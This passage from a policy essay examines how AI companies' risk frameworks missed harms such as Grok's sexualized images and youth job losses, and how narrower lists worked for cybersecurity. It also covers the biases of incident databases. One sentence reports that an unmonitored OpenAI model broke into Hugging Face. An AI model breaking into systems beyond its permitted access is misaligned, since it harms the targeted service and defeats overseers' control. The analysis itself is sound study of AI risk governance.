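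xAI could reply that it dealt with sexual images elsewhere. Its usage policy already banned pornographic depictions of real people, and it wrote in the December framework that it watched how the public used Grok on X and responded rapidly. Yet X restricted the image feature to paying users only on 8 or 9 January and added further blocks days later, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. A policy that let through more than a million images in under two weeks is poor evidence that anyone was handling the risk. The omission was a blind spot, and a plainer one than OpenAI's.

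Other companies could make the same mistake because of how they choose their categories. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) notes that Google DeepMind attributes its choice to "early research" and describes no formal process. Meta starts from catastrophic outcomes and works back to their causes, a method that is unlikely to identify harms such as a humiliating picture of one person. The latest version of its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* adds only loss of control to its earlier categories.

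The scandal changed the law more than it changed xAI's framework. In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to ban AI "nudification". Agence Europe's *EU Council and European Parliament reach agreement to simplify AI rules* links the decision to Grok. The ban covers systems that companies sell for this purpose and those they sell without reasonable measures to prevent it, according to Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps* (2026). It can therefore apply to a general chatbot. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026 (European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*), so nobody can yet judge how well it works.

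In June, between the agreement and the start of the ban, xAI (2026) published a new framework that covers the EU Code's four compulsory risks and cites the Code as its source. The company had added harmful manipulation, one of the four, but still had no category for the harm its product had just caused.

### Fewer jobs for young people

The evidence on young people's jobs is much less settled. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. In France, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but *Generative AI* (Banque de France, 2026) found no discernible fall in total headcount.

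Both French findings can be true. Suppose, with invented figures, that a firm of 100 people normally replaces the ten who leave each year with ten graduates on permanent contracts. If it hires six graduates and four temporary workers instead, permanent hiring of young people falls by 40% with no change in total headcount.

AI may not be the cause, however. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). A weak economy could explain that pattern.

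The Bletchley organisers excluded mass automation in 2023 and said that other bodies were dealing with it. On present evidence, this was a defensible priority. The UK government still covered job losses in its discussion paper and later in the *Chronic Risks Analysis*. Companies have a different excuse for leaving the subject out of their frameworks, since no test of a model before release can show how many graduates employers will hire.

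The weakness of this defence is that employment figures show a harm only after it has happened. If AI turns out to have caused the 19% gap, some young people will have missed the first years of a career by the time officials agree on the cause. Governments that left the subject to labour statisticians therefore need to decide in advance how large a gap would make them act.

### Where the narrow lists worked

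A short list can work well for a risk it includes, as cybersecurity shows. OpenAI had tracked cybersecurity since 2023, so by late 2025 it had years of tests to compare. Its models' scores on hacking exercises rose from 27% in August to 76% in November, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Seeks AI Safety-Focused 'Head of Preparedness'* (2025). OpenAI then began planning as if every new model could reach its High threshold.

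That December Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that the company was hiring a new head of preparedness. He named two challenges, the effect of models on mental health and their growing skill at computer security. Only computer security was a tracked category, so it was the only one of the two with a threshold that could delay a release.

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. Anthropic gave it to selected organisations so that they could secure their software before attackers had similar tools. In its 2024 policy, Anthropic set no formal threshold for cyberattacks, but it listed them as a capability to investigate and raised the idea of limiting access to models that were good at them.

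Epoch AI (2026), a research group that measures AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. Attackers need to turn a flaw into a working attack, while defenders mostly need to find and repair it. Epoch's finding therefore supports keeping the model from the public but leaves some doubt about how much the selected organisations gained.

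The restriction on this class of model lasted about two months, until Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use in June with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. That was a modest head start, but Anthropic could act before any known disaster because it had already been looking for this capability. The companies facing lawsuits over chatbots took many of their precautions after people had died.

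Listing a risk doesn't guarantee protection against it, as OpenAI found when one of its unmonitored models broke into Hugging Face. Some of the states now suing OpenAI cite that incident along with suicides and bad medical advice, and Iowa has a separate claim over the testing of autonomous agents.

### What 499 reported incidents show

Individual cases can be unrepresentative, so larger collections are useful. Li and colleagues examined 499 generative AI incidents from two public databases, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository. They recorded up to two harms for each incident and every failure that contributed to it.

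| Failure | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 198 |
| Problematic collection or use of data | 86 |
| Undisclosed or unwelcome use | 80 |
| False statements by a model | 56 |
| Failure of a safety feature | 13 |

Malicious use contributed to 40% of the incidents, mostly through impersonation, political fakes, scams and pornographic images of people who had not consented. Few company frameworks have a category for any of these. The companies include misuse, the most common failure, but concentrate on its rarest forms, which is reasonable only if rare attacks could be bad enough to outweigh the common ones.

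Most of the people harmed had not been using AI. Li and colleagues argue that tests of a model's capabilities mainly protect its users, while people shown in deepfakes depend on rules about how others may use the model. They also found that every tool they could identify behind fake nude images ran on an open-source model. The largest known flood of such images came from a commercial chatbot in December 2025, when an official who had read the paper that May might sensibly have been concentrating on open models.

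An earlier study by Velázquez and colleagues reached nearly opposite conclusions from 639 incidents. Most of the harm fell on people using the AI system, and most of it was not malicious. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the earlier study covering all kinds of AI. That is plausible, but Velázquez and colleagues also used language models to classify incidents, while Li and colleagues did it by hand. Priorities based on incident data therefore depend partly on which systems a study covers and how it classifies incidents.

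### Why incident databases have a frame of their own

Both databases used by Li and colleagues define an incident as a single event, and AIAAIC specifies that it must be sudden. The UK's national register has a similar rule that excludes chronic risks. The databases can therefore include a teenager's death but probably not three years of growing isolation. Li and colleagues say their data is likely to miss addiction, isolation and the loss of critical thinking.

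An event also has to be visible. Journalists readily report a faked video of a celebrity, but a company has little reason to publicise a safety feature that failed in testing, and an employee who secretly uses a chatbot at work will try to hide it. Somebody must then attribute the harm to AI, which is easy when a lawyer cites court cases that a chatbot invented but very hard when a graduate gets no reply to a job application.

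Counting incidents also hides their size. The OECD's monitor has an entry for the whole Grok episode, so a simple count can give millions of images the same weight as one lawyer's mistake. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) describes all three million images as non-consensual, although the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which did the underlying research, had cautioned that it did not determine consent.

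The categories used to sort incidents also affect the results. *Not My Voice!* (Hutiri, Papakyriakopoulos and Xiang, 2024) describes the different schemes. One scheme for the AI Incident Database covers physical health, financial loss, infrastructure, the environment and human rights, and groups the rest as other tangible or intangible harms. A case of emotional dependence would probably go into that last group, where a reader could overlook it. AIAAIC has a category for anthropomorphism, the tendency to treat a machine as a person, so the same case would be easier to find there.

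Li and colleagues adapted categories from earlier taxonomies to fit the incidents and ended with 41 harms. The only one missing from the literature they had reviewed was the flooding of places meant for human work, such as magazines that closed submissions after receiving too many AI-written stories. This suggests that the early taxonomies were fairly complete, though people who sort incidents into existing categories are also less likely to notice a new one. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *December 2025 Update* (2025) then added this study and a taxonomy based on 135 chatbot incidents. A bias in what journalists report can therefore pass into the lists that institutions use as checklists.

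Incident data can show that a list left out a common harm, but it can't show that biological weapons or loss of control didn't belong on the list. Suppose a certain kind of AI catastrophe has a 2% chance of occurring each year. The chance of seeing none in three years is 0.98 cubed, or about 94%, so three years without one would give officials almost no evidence about whether the risk was 2% or zero.

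### Whether hindsight makes every omission look foreseeable

A defender of the short lists could object that these verdicts are too easy to reach in hindsight. The MIT repository contains more than 1,700 risks, so almost any future harm will match one that someone has already named. If a single entry in an old taxonomy were enough to fault an institution for leaving out a risk, every institution would be at fault every year.

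The objection to the naming test is valid, because the test has become too weak to rely on by itself. It is fairer to judge an institution by what it knew when it last revised its list. OpenAI's decision in 2023 is easy to excuse, but neither its April 2025 revision nor xAI's update to its framework required predicting anything. OpenAI's revision came six months after the first prominent lawsuit over a companion chatbot and eight months after the company's own warning about emotional reliance. Fake nude images had been a familiar kind of incident for years when xAI made its update.

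How much blame a company deserves also depends on how much money and effort it would have taken to act. OpenAI could add a test for emotional reliance without dropping its work on biological weapons risks, and before releasing its image editor to the public, xAI could have checked whether it would undress strangers. It would be less fair to blame a company for not running an expensive programme against a harm that only a few researchers expected.

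Testing the lists also means counting the warnings that did not come true. Before the 2024 elections, many people expected AI fakes to mislead voters on a large scale, and OpenAI was then tracking persuasion. Li and colleagues cite a review of 78 election deepfakes by Kapoor and Narayanan, who concluded that political misinformation is not mainly an AI problem, because spreading a false story is harder than making one. This somewhat supports OpenAI's later decision to drop persuasion. But Li and colleagues also found fakes that did damage, such as an image of an explosion at the Pentagon that made the US stock market dip briefly.

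Hindsight can also make a useful precaution look unnecessary. If no major cyberattack follows the release of models like Mythos, people may decide that Anthropic overreacted in April 2026. But an incident database would contain no record of an attack whether the precaution prevented one or was never needed.
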